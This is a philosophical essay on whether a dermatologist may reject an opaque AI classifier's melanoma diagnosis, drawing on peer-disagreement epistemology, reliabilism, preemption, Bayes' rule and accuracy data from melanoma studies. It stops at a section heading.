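# When a Doctor May Reject an AI Diagnosis She Cannot Reconstruct

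## What happens when a doctor and an opaque diagnostic system disagree

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now produce diagnoses from photographs, scans and written case histories, and these sometimes differ from the doctor's. Philosophers and bioethicists have argued for several years over what the doctor should do when this happens. The problem is hardest when the system is opaque, meaning that a competent user cannot follow its steps from input to output. The doctor then cannot reconstruct the system's diagnosis, that is, retrace the reasons or steps behind it well enough to check them.

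Suppose a dermatologist examines a patient's mole and judges it benign with 80% confidence. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, then labels it melanoma, a potentially lethal skin cancer, without giving a reason. Researchers have validated the classifier by testing it on patients whose pictures were not used to build it.

The case adapts one from *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020), by the philosopher Thomas Grote and the data scientist Philipp Berens. In the original, a clinician is 0.8 confident that a patient has one skin disease, and an algorithm names a different disease with similar confidence. Grote and Berens ask whether she should wake her superior for another opinion, or whether the superior would have a right to be angry because the algorithm had already given a clear answer. Replacing their two unnamed diseases with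 a harmless mole and a melanoma keeps the structure but makes one mistake far more harmful than the other, since a missed melanoma can kill and an unnecessary biopsy leaves a small scar.

"Disagreement" is a slightly misleading word here. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) use it only to mean that the system's output differs from the doctor's preferred course, and they deny that this makes the system an agent with opinions. That limited meaning is enough for the mole case.

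### How the system gets its answer

Older diagnostic programs followed rules that experts wrote down and a reader could go through one by one, but a modern image classifier contains no such list. Its builders start with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations governed by millions of adjustable numbers. They feed it a photograph labeled, for example, "melanoma" or "nevus" (a mole), and compare its output with the label. Then they shift each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this over many thousands of photographs. The result is a formula that turns pixels into a score. People choose the threshold that converts the score into a report.

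ADAE ("All Data Are Ext") is a real, open-source classifier of this kind that won an international melanoma competition in 2020. According to Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, its makers trained it on 58,457 lesions, 5,106 of them labelled melanoma. It pools the outputs of 90 networks, some of which also take in the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion. Nobody gave it a description of what a melanoma looks like. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* similarly reports that a well-known 2017 network, which performed as well as 21 dermatologists, "generated its own diagnostic criteria" during training.

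Unlike the image classifier, a language model that offers diagnoses is trained first to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and then to give useful answers. The dermatologist can type in the patient's history and ask why the model suspects melanoma, and it will give a reason in good English, which the image classifier cannot do. But the model generates the reason word by word, just as it generated the diagnosis, and nothing guarantees that the reason describes the computation that produced the diagnosis. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out that these models have no insight into their own machinery either.

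Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) separates three sources of opacity, and Grote and Berens apply her scheme to medicine. The first is secrecy, where a company withholds its code or data. The second is lack of training, where the code is available but the user cannot read it. The third is complexity, where the mathematics takes a form that no human can grasp. ADAE's complexity would remain even with better disclosure and training. Its code and training data are already public, and a dermatologist who also took a degree in machine learning would still have 90 networks whose combined arithmetic yields one number for one mole. No step in that arithmetic would be labelled "irregular border".

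Opacity also depends on who must decide and how soon. An earlier post on Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases the philosopher Paul Humphreys as saying that a process is opaque when the person who must decide cannot examine its steps in time. The post adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense, and sometimes to themselves. For example, the dermatologist may be unable to say exactly what made the mole look harmless.

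### Measuring error and reliability

She can still learn how often the classifier errs. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a reader, human or machine, correctly calls melanoma. Specificity is the share of other lesions that the reader correctly clears. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, give the standard formulas:

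sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Here TP is the number of melanomas the reader caught, and FN is the number the reader missed. TN is the number of other lesions the reader cleared, and FP is the number the reader wrongly flagged. If the mole the dermatologist is examining is a melanoma, the chance that the classifier would report melanoma is its sensitivity. If the mole is benign, that chance is one minus its specificity.

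Heinlein and colleagues compared ADAE with the dermatologists who had examined the patients in person at German university hospitals. Pathologists determined the true diagnosis by examining tissue under a microscope.

| | Melanomas caught (of 653) | Sensitivity | Other lesions cleared (of 918) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | 602 | 0.922 | 618 | 0.673 |
| Dermatologists | 479 | 0.734 | 760 | 0.828 |

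These figures depend on the threshold. Heinlein and colleagues chose one that would keep sensitivity above 85 per cent on data from a separate hospital. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) ran the same algorithm on other patients and aimed for 95 per cent. They got a sensitivity of 96.8 per cent and a specificity of 37.4 per cent. As the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* points out, this means that roughly six in ten lesions that were not melanoma got a positive result. A dermatologist can therefore conclude little from a bare report of "melanoma" until she knows the threshold. The figures also depend on which lesions were tested. Every lesion in the German study looked suspicious enough for a surgeon to remove it, so the error rates may not carry over to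 a mole that looks ordinary to an experienced doctor.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right at that confidence. The dermatologist is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the moles she calls benign with confidence 0.8 are benign. A classifier is overconfident if it gives its melanoma reports a score of 0.8 but only about 60 per cent of them are correct. It might still rank moles from least to most dangerous very well, because calibration and accuracy are separate properties.

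An epistemic peer is someone, or arguably something, as likely as oneself to be right on the question at hand. Could a classifier be one? When Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues pooled the prospective studies of melanoma diagnosis, AI systems averaged 80.9 per cent sensitivity and dermatologists 78.6, with specificity near 75 per cent for both. But individual results for AI sensitivity ranged from 16.4 to 100 per cent, and most of the studies had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients. A dermatologist therefore can't tell from the average whether a particular system is her peer on a particular kind of lesion. Pozzi and colleagues doubt, more basically, whether the concept fits software, because philosophers often define peerhood by intelligence and freedom from bias, which hardly apply to it. Defining peerhood by the likelihood of being right avoids this problem but raises another,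 which the table above illustrates. ADAE and the dermatologists have nearly the same balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (0.798 against 0.781), but they make quite different mistakes.

The mole's colour, border and history are evidence about the patient. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable a judgement is, though Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, notes that philosophers also use the term for evidence about which opinions one's evidence supports. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha works out a conclusion from her dials, gauges and maps, then notices that at her altitude she risks hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the reasoner feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that height get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on whether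 her conclusion is right, but it does affect how far she should trust her own reasoning. For the dermatologist, the counterpart might be the tenth hour of a shift, or the finding that doctors like her missed about a quarter of the melanomas in the German study. The classifier's report is evidence about the mole, because such reports are more common when melanoma is present, and it is also higher-order evidence, because it is a sign that she may have misread what she saw.

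An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that a source's output is no guide to the truth in this case. If a dermatologist learns that a nurse uploaded a photograph of a different patient's skin, she loses her reason to think the mole malignant but gains no new reason to think it benign. Other facts can weaken her reason without removing it. Heinlein and colleagues report how well ADAE ranked melanomas above other lesions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.920 on pigmented lesions and 0.673 on unpigmented ones, though the second figure is based on only 51 lesions and its confidence interval extends below 0.5. A doctor examining an unpigmented lesion would therefore have some reason to trust the output less, though hardly to ignore it. Whether opacity itself is an undercutting defeater is one of the main points in dispute.

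### Grote and Berens's stalemate

In the philosophy of disagreement, the equal weight view holds that someone who learns that a peer disagrees with them should give the peer's judgement as much weight as their own. The steadfast view holds that they may sometimes keep their belief.

Grote and Berens think neither solves their clinician's problem, partly because she cannot compare her confidence score with the algorithm's. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but hers reports how sure she feels, while the algorithm's is calculated with a formula, and deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. Grote and Berens say the best decision rule would be clear if both scores were accurate and well calibrated. As things stand, she can hardly combine them, and she must either keep her diagnosis or defer, which means adopting the system's diagnosis because the system gave it.

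The German data partly support them. The dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, Heinlein and colleagues sorted ADAE's scores into a comparable scale, and the two sets of ratings had a low correlation. But both were related to accuracy. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 0.508, about chance level, on the lesions they were least sure of to 0.899 on those they were surest of. ADAE's rose from 0.526 to 0.979 across its own scale. The clinician lacks a way to weigh her confidence against the system's, and records like these could eventually provide one. That part of the stalemate looks more like a gap in the evidence of 2020 than a permanent feature of opaque systems.

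The clinician also cannot question the algorithm. If a colleague had called the mole a melanoma, she could ask what he saw and whether he had considered the regular border. The algorithm offers at best a score and perhaps a map of which image regions mattered.

Philosophy doesn't settle the disagreement either. On Grote and Berens's reading, the doctor should defer to the algorithm under the equal weight view and keep her own diagnosis under the steadfast view. But the equal weight view alone doesn't support deferring. Giving a peer's judgement as much weight as one's own normally means splitting the difference, so two peers who are equally confident in incompatible diagnoses should both suspend judgement. Deferring requires the further premise that the algorithm is the better judge. If the algorithm is strictly a peer, the clinician in their example would have a reason to wake her superior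 after all.

Grote and Berens do not claim to settle the philosophical debate, and they give reasons both for and against deferring to the algorithm. They call deference a reasonable choice, especially for a novice, because several experts' opinions probably went into training and validating the algorithm. But they also say that deference lacks proper epistemic support. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's principle that a person may take someone else's word if she has no contrary evidence and recognises that the other person is well placed to know, and better placed than she is. They argue that a clinician cannot assess how well placed an algorithm is if it is opaque and overconfident. Pozzi and colleagues list the paper among those that favour deferring, which leaves out this objection.

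The two halves may be compatible if deferring can be a sensible policy for a beginner who has nothing better to go on, without justifying her in believing the diagnosis. But the claim that nobody can assess the algorithm's position is too strong, since Heinlein and colleagues measured ADAE's error rates without retracing any of its steps. The dermatologist cannot tell from such measurements whether her patient's mole is among the errors, and for that she would want the algorithm's reasons.

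### Belief, action and justification

Writers on these cases often don't distinguish between what the doctor should believe, what she should do next for the patient, and what she can justify to others.

Dermatologists often want a lesion removed even when they think it is probably not melanoma. In the German study surgeons removed every lesion, although the counts in the table imply that the dermatologists had labelled 934 of the 1,571 as something other than melanoma. Some of those were other cancers that needed treatment anyway. For many of the rest, the doctor evidently thought melanoma less likely than not but still wanted the tissue examined under a microscope. Marchetti and colleagues asked dermatologists separately for a probability of melanoma and a management choice. A 2021 trial by MacLellan and colleagues treated the dermatologists' recommendations about excision as diagnoses,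 which counted caution as diagnostic error. Scored this way, the dermatologists' specificity was 29.3 per cent, against 78.8 and 75.3 per cent for two algorithms. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues call the reduction artificial.

So the dermatologist can keep believing that the mole is benign and still take a biopsy, repeat the photograph or ask the patient to come back in a few months. Her choice depends partly on things unrelated to whether the mole is malignant, such as how much the patient minds a scar or weeks of worry. Pozzi and Jongsma make the general point in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that medical decisions are rarely about facts alone. They leave open whether the doctor should tell the patient about the disagreement.

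If a patient asks why the dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless, she can point to its border and colour. If she adopts the classifier's diagnosis instead, she can cite its record but nothing about this mole. This seems to favour her own judgement, but Grote and Berens also describe a pressure to defer. A doctor who keeps her diagnosis and turns out to be wrong will look as though she ignored evidence, so deferring is a tempting way to protect herself. The choice that is easiest to defend afterwards may be neither the most probable diagnosis nor the best for the patient.

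### Rejecting an output and dismissing it

A doctor rejects the classifier's report of melanoma if she does not adopt that diagnosis as her own conclusion. She dismisses the report if she gives it no weight. A dermatologist who still thinks the mole is benign, but takes a biopsy because the report has made her less sure, has rejected the report without dismissing it. If she thinks the report is worthless and sends the patient home as she would have done without it, she has dismissed it. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* likewise lists overriding a score and disregarding it as separate responses.

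Pozzi and colleagues give an example from another field. Their fictional Dr Parker has a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while she had planned to give none and watch the patient closely. On reflection, she might settle on a short course of blood thinners. She would not have followed the recommendation, but it would still have changed the patient's treatment.

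A doctor can reject the system's report if her reasons for her own diagnosis outweigh it once she has counted it as evidence. To dismiss the report, she needs an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the report supports its diagnosis, strong enough to leave it with no evidential value. Learning that the system was given a photograph of the wrong patient would be one. A dermatologist who sets the output aside only because she cannot see how the system reached it has dismissed it, so she owes an argument that opacity alone leaves the report with no evidential value.

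## The case for deferring to the more reliable system

Some philosophers think that the report of a well-tested system, opaque or not, can be better evidence than the doctor's own examination. If so, it seems that she ought to adopt its diagnosis. The argument runs:

1. On a question of diagnosis, a doctor ought, other things equal, to follow the most reliable source available to her.
2. Tests on patients can show that a system is that source, even if nobody can say how it works.
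3. So when a system has passed such tests, she ought, other things equal, to align her diagnosis with its output.

The first premise, as Bjerring and Busch state it in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, is that a practitioner who knows of a source more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is should treat it as an expert and align her verdicts with it. They expect AI systems to become such sources for cancer, heart disease and other conditions, so they think practitioners have "an obligation, everything being equal, to follow epistemically superior AI systems".

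They support this with an analogy. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read a magnetic resonance (MR) image should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more about the field, diagnoses more reliably and predicts more accurately. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in all these respects, the specialist should adopt its output for the same reasons.

A lot depends on that supposition. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that they are assuming it and setting aside the problems with present systems: researchers struggle to reproduce published results, no standard measures exist for comparing systems with doctors, and developers need not disclose the situations in which their systems fail. They also assume that the system will have more information than the doctor. In the mole case, the dermatologist has more. The classifier gets a photograph and perhaps the patient's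 age, while the dermatologist can feel the mole, look at the patient's other moles and ask whether this one has changed. Bjerring and Busch mention a system for reading retinal scans that had an error rate of 5.5 per cent, against 6.7 and 6.8 for the two best specialists in the study. The gap shrank considerably when the clinicians could use the patient's history and notes, as they ordinarily would. A junior doctor with less information might therefore have a stronger obligation to accept the output than an experienced one, a point Bjerring and Busch credit to a reviewer.

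"Everything being equal" leaves room for exceptions. Bjerring and Busch say that if medical judgement includes practical know-how that nobody can encode in a program, this may help to excuse a practitioner who departs from the system's recommendation. "Excuse" is an odd word here. If the dermatologist's know-how makes her better than the classifier at diagnosing a certain kind of mole, the classifier isn't the superior source for those moles, so she has no obligation to defer to it and needs no excuse. If her know-how doesn't make her better, it is hard to see why it should excuse her. Bjerring and Busch don't pursue this further, and go on to argue that the obligation, though real, conflicts with patient-centred medicine.

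### Reliability without a mechanism

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend something close to the second premise with a theory called computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán and Jongsma apply this to algorithms, using the example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time.

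The theory needs a way to tell reliable algorithms from unreliable ones. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators that Durán and Formanek proposed for computer simulations. The first is verification and validation, which compares an algorithm's answers with known solutions and experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model. For the mole classifier, an analyst might photograph the same mole in different light and see whether the label changes. The other two are the algorithm's record of successes and failures, and expert judgement. A hospital could collect all four for an opaque system such as ADAE.

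Durán and Jongsma then add transparency to the list, although they say in their abstract that computational reliabilism does not require it. Later they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. If it were necessary, nobody could show that an opaque system is reliable, and the second premise would fail. The argument still works if transparency is only one of several things that can raise confidence in an algorithm, and they also describe it that way.

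The theory also doesn't settle disagreements between the classifier and the dermatologist. According to its formal statement, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that first succeeded by luck. That justifies some trust in the classifier's report, but it doesn't show that the report is better than the dermatologist's diagnosis, because she is fairly reliable herself. To defer, she needs evidence comparing the classifier's reliability with her own, preferably from a clinic like hers. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

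Doctors already rely on many things they can't explain. Durán and Jongsma give the example of MRI scanners, which physicians often don't fully understand. But physicists do understand them, and the radiologist reads the image herself, whereas the classifier supplies the diagnosis. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London drew a closer comparison, to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. If good results can justify prescribing such a drug, they can presumably justify consulting a classifier whose mechanism nobody can follow. This is good support for the second premise, but it helps less with disagreement, because the classifier's report, unlike a drug, contradicts the doctor's own reading of the patient.

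In his Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra asks what a doctor must know about a system to rely on it rationally. He distinguishes accuracy peers, who are peers in the sense used so far, from rationality peers, who are equally likely to respond rationally to the evidence. It is hard to tell how rationally an opaque system responds to a photograph, but its developers can report its sensitivity and specificity. Mishra concludes that a doctor can judge how far to rely on the system by the accuracy of its outputs, without an explanation of how it works.

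Accuracy figures don't always show which source is more reliable, however. Mishra cites pooled figures in which the best imaging models had a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 92.5 per cent, against 86.4 and 90.5 for the best human practitioners, and asks whether such a small lead makes the models superior or just peers. The German melanoma study is harder to interpret because the ranking depends on the measure used. ADAE had slightly higher balanced accuracy, but the dermatologists diagnosed more of the 1,571 lesions correctly, 1,239 to ADAE's 1,220. Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy will still consider ADAE the better source, because it missed fewer melanomas. The instruction to follow the most reliable source is therefore incomplete until someone has decided how much each kind of error matters.

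### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor may be justified in trusting a reliable algorithm's result without yet being justified in acting on it. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, to be safe. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects that seem proportionate only once the infection is certain. The physicians accept the same result and share the same principle, but treat the baby differently. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors should not follow even a trusted recommendation blindly.

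Accepting the algorithm's diagnosis limits the doctor's next step more in some cases than in others. With the baby, both courses carry serious risks, so accepting the result does little to settle what to do. With the mole, a dermatologist who comes to believe that it is melanoma has almost no reason left to avoid a biopsy.

### The restaurant bill

The general practitioner in Bjerring and Busch's analogy was unsure, and a person without a firm opinion gives up little by accepting an expert's. The dermatologist already has a diagnosis, and it isn't obvious why she should defer to a classifier that, by her reading of the mole, has just made a mistake.

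The case for deferring can draw on the reasoning behind the equal weight view. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines that he is one of five people splitting a restaurant bill evenly, with a 20 per cent tip. He and a friend each work out the shares in their heads, and he gets $43 while she gets $45. They have done this many times before, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is especially tired or feels more or less sure than usual, and neither has had much more wine than the other. Christensen thinks he should become less confident of $43 and more confident of $45, until he is about equally confident of each.

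Each diner knows only the other's answer and track record, which is roughly what the dermatologist knows about the classifier. If the example is sound, a source's answer can give someone reason to change her mind even though she cannot reconstruct how the source reached it.

Christensen also describes two doctors in the same practice who disagree about a gravely ill patient after studying the same records and literature. Each gives 65 per cent to his or her own explanation of the symptoms and 35 per cent to the other's. The first doctor's explanation calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for him to admit that the evidence supports his colleague's view just as well and then order the treatment because he happens to hold the other view. He must either think that she has weighed the evidence less well or move towards her opinion.

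Could he think she has weighed it less well simply because her answer seems wrong to him? The philosopher Richard Foley, whom Christensen quotes, comes close to saying yes. Foley holds that each of us has some reason to trust other people's opinions, but that a conflict with our own opinion can remove that reason, "because, by my lights, the person has become unreliable".

Views that require a person to move towards a dissenter usually don't let that person dismiss the dissenter by appealing to the disputed conclusion. According to *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (Christensen 2011), these views rest partly on the independence principle, which says that one must assess the dissenter's credentials independently of one's own initial reasoning on the disputed matter. The diner therefore cannot argue that his friend must have slipped because the answer is $43, since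 they disagree about whether it is $43.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that giving one's own view extra weight leads to absurdity. A person could come to think he is better than his adviser merely by noting their disagreements and assuming that the adviser made most of the mistakes. Suppose a dermatologist disagrees with a classifier forty times in a month and, without checking any pathology reports, counts each disagreement as the classifier's error. By the end of the month she would seem to have strong evidence against it.

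The independence principle still lets her discount the classifier for reasons that don't depend on her own diagnosis. She may set its report aside because the photograph is blurred, or because the lesion is unpigmented and the classifier did poorly on such lesions in testing. These would be reasons to doubt the report whatever she thought of this mole. She may not set it aside because the mole has a regular border, if the border is what led her to call the mole benign. Elga adds that some reports are too absurd to follow. If his weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. A dermatologist could likewise conclude that a classifier was faulty if it reported melanoma in a photograph of a shirt button. This exception needs careful handling, because an output can also seem absurd to someone who is wrong.

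With a peer, this reasoning leads only to even odds on who is right. Elga says that the equal weight view extends to superiors and inferiors, so a doctor should move further towards a source that she has independent reason to consider better than herself. This raises the question of whether she should ever defer to it completely.

### Replacing the doctor's reasons or adding to them

The philosophers Linda Zagzebski and Arnon Keren hold that an authority's judgement preempts one's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them and they no longer count for or against the conclusion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the corresponding view about machines AI preemptionism. On this view, a dermatologist who recognises a classifier as an authority on moles should stop weighing a mole's colour and border herself. If the classifier labels the mole melanoma, she should believe it is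 melanoma because of that label.

Whether software can be an authority is disputed, since the usual definitions require an authority to have beliefs or give testimony. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) paraphrases an alternative from the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who counts as an authority anything that provides indications of the truth strong enough that one should adopt the belief they suggest. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age, which reduces authority to mere reliability. Someone who wants the doctor to defer could accept this, because the argument from reliability doesn't require the classifier to be an authority in any richer sense. People believe a ring count even though a tree can't give reasons for it. But botanists know why rings track age, which makes it much easier to tell when a count will mislead.

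Another defence of deference compares the system with a human expert. Bell reports Amber Ross's observation that expert reasoning is often opaque to laypeople, who are nonetheless justified in deferring. Ross starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's conditions: the laypeople haven't done the expert's reasoning, couldn't do it, and couldn't assess the evidence behind it. These conditions describe the patient well, but the dermatologist has examined the mole, knows how to diagnose moles and can assess the evidence. So the comparison gives the patient a better reason to defer than it gives the dermatologist.

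The main argument for preemption applies to specialists too. Lange calls it the track-record argument and traces it to Zagzebski and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The argument is that if a source reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to reach the truth by believing what it reports. Doing anything less, such as balancing its answer against your own evidence, risks making you less accurate, because it lets your less reliable judgment alter a more reliable answer.

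Lange thinks that AI worsens the known problems with preemption. Authorities sometimes miss considerations that a non-expert has, and the user of an opaque but impressive system may assume that its output already reflects what she knows. People can also keep deferring to a bad authority, which is easier when it never signals doubt or shows its reasoning. Finally, a person who gives up her own grounds for a belief normally gets some of the expert's grounds in exchange, but a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning in favour of an opaque output gets a diagnosis without any of the grounds for it.

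Lange therefore prefers a total evidence account, in which the system's output is one reason among the doctor's others and she integrates it with them. To make this usable, he gives four conditions under which she should withhold or revisit deference:

- The question lies outside the domain in which researchers have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
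- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees with it.
- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise she defers. This makes the rule less of an alternative to preemption than Lange suggests. Suppose that none of the four conditions holds, and the dermatologist's only reason for doubt is how the border looks to her in the same photograph. Under Lange's definition she should weigh that impression along with the output, but under his rule she should defer. In such cases the rule works like preemption with a list of exceptions. It is also unclear whether she counts as a comparably reliable authority herself under the third condition. If she does, she never has to defer when she disagrees with the system; otherwise, she has already conceded that it is the better judge.

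Adding the output to her other evidence in a stricter sense takes some arithmetic. Mishra considers Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If P is the doctor's probability of disease before she sees a positive report, then afterwards it should be:

P × sensitivity / [P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose the dermatologist gives melanoma a probability of 0.2, and a system with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75 reports melanoma. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability is (0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43. She still thinks the mole is more likely benign than not, so she rejects the report, but her probability of melanoma has more than doubled. A preemptionist would have her adopt the diagnosis of melanoma.

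Mishra objects that this method leaves out the doctor's own reliability. Three clinicians with sensitivity and specificity of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 who each start with a probability of 0.2 would all end with 0.43, although the best of them is clearly better than the system and the worst is not. This omission is serious if the clinicians are poorly calibrated, but it seems to matter less if they are well calibrated, because a calibrated 0.2 already reflects how often the clinician is wrong. The method also assumes that the doctor and the system don't tend to make errors on the same moles, which is doubtful when both use the same picture.

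Preemption and total evidence differ most clearly when the doctor knows something that the system doesn't. In Elga's example, his forecaster gives rain a probability of 5 per cent, but she doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should adopt the probability she would give if she were told about the seeding, not her 5 per cent. Elga calls an adviser an expert if one simply adopts her opinion, and a guru if one first corrects her opinion for one's extra information. If P′ is the adviser's probability function, H is the claim and X is the extra information, one adopts P′(H) from an expert and P′(H given X) from a guru.

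A patient who says that the mole has doubled in size since spring gives the dermatologist information of this kind. If the classifier has reported a benign mole, under strict preemption she must believe the report and ignore the growth, which can't be right. But she can't easily treat the classifier as a guru either. It has no input for growth, so there is no P′(H given X) to look up, and she has to estimate the correction herself. With a language model, she can type in the new fact and ask again, which Lange suggests as one way to bring a neglected reason back in.

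The two views also differ when the doctor and the system agree. If both independently think that a mole is probably melanoma, a total evidence account allows her to be more confident than either was alone. Mishra discusses this effect as "synergy". On a preemptionist account, the system's opinion replaces hers, so the agreement adds nothing. Only a total evidence account distinguishes a dermatologist who was barely leaning towards "benign" from one who was almost certain.

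Sometimes, though, both views give the same advice. If the doctor and the system have the same information, and she has never been right when they disagreed, adding her opinion to the system's output changes nothing.

### Average superiority and this patient

The usual objection to deferring is that a system can be better on average without being better for a particular patient. Mishra makes the objection precise by comparing which cases the system and the doctor get wrong. He calls a system strictly superior if it gets right every case that the doctor gets right, and some that she gets wrong. A system is non-strictly superior if it is more accurate overall but gets some cases wrong that she gets right.

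Imagine a doctor who correctly classifies 80 of 100 moles as malignant or benign. System A is right about the same 80 and 8 more. System B is right about 90, including all 20 that the doctor gets wrong, but it is wrong about 10 that she gets right.

| | Correct out of 100 | Disagreements with the doctor | System correct when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 88 | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| System B | 90 | 30 | 20 (67%) |

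System B is more accurate, but the doctor has more reason to defer to System A when it disagrees with her. Mishra thinks she should defer completely to a strictly superior system and only partly to one that is superior but not strictly so, though he softens this when the latter is far more accurate overall. Eight disagreements are also a small sample, so even a perfect record in them calls for some caution. Still, the example shows that the doctor most needs to know how often the system has been right when it contradicted someone like her, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

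It is true that System B's higher average accuracy doesn't show that it is right about this mole. But when there are only two possible diagnoses and the doctor and System B have judged the same cases, the one with more correct answers must have been right in more than half of their disagreements. The cases on which they agree add equally to both totals, so the whole difference comes from the cases on which they disagree. If all the doctor knows is that they disagree, System B is therefore more likely to be right. To keep her diagnosis on the grounds that it is more probable, she needs something that distinguishes this disagreement from the others.

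The track-record argument also applies to occasional exceptions. A doctor who always defers to System B gets 90 moles right. If she overrules it in 6 of the 30 disagreements, and is no better than chance at choosing which 6, she will on average be right in 2 of them and wrong in 4, and her total falls to 88. If she chooses well and is right in 4 of the 6, her total rises to 92, more than she or System B could reach alone. When both kinds of error count equally, her exceptions help only if she is right in more than half of them.

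This is a strong reply to a doctor who overrules the system on a hunch, but it doesn't show that she should never overrule it, because doctors may be able to recognise some of the cases in which they are more likely to be right. In the German study, the dermatologists did much better on the lesions about which they felt surest. But that result doesn't show how they did when they felt sure and ADAE disagreed. Mishra asks researchers to publish this kind of record, and notes that doctors wouldn't have to work with the system to produce it. For each image, someone would write down the model's output, the doctor's diagnosis and which was right. For moles that surgeons remove, the pathologist already determines which was right.

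## The case for keeping one's own diagnosis

A system that is more accurate than a doctor is still sometimes wrong, and she may be right that it is wrong about her patient. But that possibility alone is not enough to make keeping her diagnosis reasonable. Philosophers have offered four kinds of reason: she may have read the evidence correctly, an opaque output may not give her knowledge, she may be unable to explain the output to her patient, and software may lack the standing of an expert. Some of these would justify keeping her diagnosis, while others would only justify declining to adopt the system's.

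### Reading the evidence correctly

In a well-known 2005 defence of the steadfast view, the philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that what a person should believe depends on what her evidence supports, and that two peers who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence haven't responded to it equally well. If the mole's border, colour and history really do support a benign diagnosis, and the dermatologist reached that diagnosis because of them, she has reasoned as she should, even if someone else gets the mole wrong.

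In a later version of his view, from 2010, Kelly gave the dissenter more weight, holding that what one should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. He supported this version with a problem for the equal weight view, which can be restated with moles. Suppose a mole's features support a 0.1 probability of melanoma, but two careless dermatologists give it 0.7 and 0.9. Splitting the difference gives 0.8, which the equal weight view seems to make reasonable for both of them, although nothing about the mole supports it. Kelly concludes that the original evidence, here the mole's features, must also count.

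A dermatologist who has misread a lesion's border feels just as she would if she had read it correctly. So if she may keep her diagnosis only when she has responded correctly to the evidence, she can't tell whether she may keep it. A defender of Kelly can reply that any demand to believe what the evidence supports has this problem, since nobody has an infallible test for having met it. That seems right, but the dermatologist still has no way to check whether she meets the standard.

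His view also requires her to respond correctly to the classifier's report, because the report is part of her evidence. If she has read good evidence correctly, she can sometimes keep her diagnosis after a contrary report, but she should be less confident in it. In the Bayes' rule example, a report of melanoma raised her probability of melanoma from 0.2 to 0.43. She can still think that the mole is probably benign, but she can't remain 80 per cent confident of it. If the mole's features had justified a probability of only 0.05, the same report would have raised it to about 0.14.

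Kelly accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh one's own reading of the evidence. But ADAE pools 90 networks trained on largely the same photographs, so its diagnosis hardly counts as 90 independent opinions against the doctor's.

### Knowing more about oneself than about the dissenter

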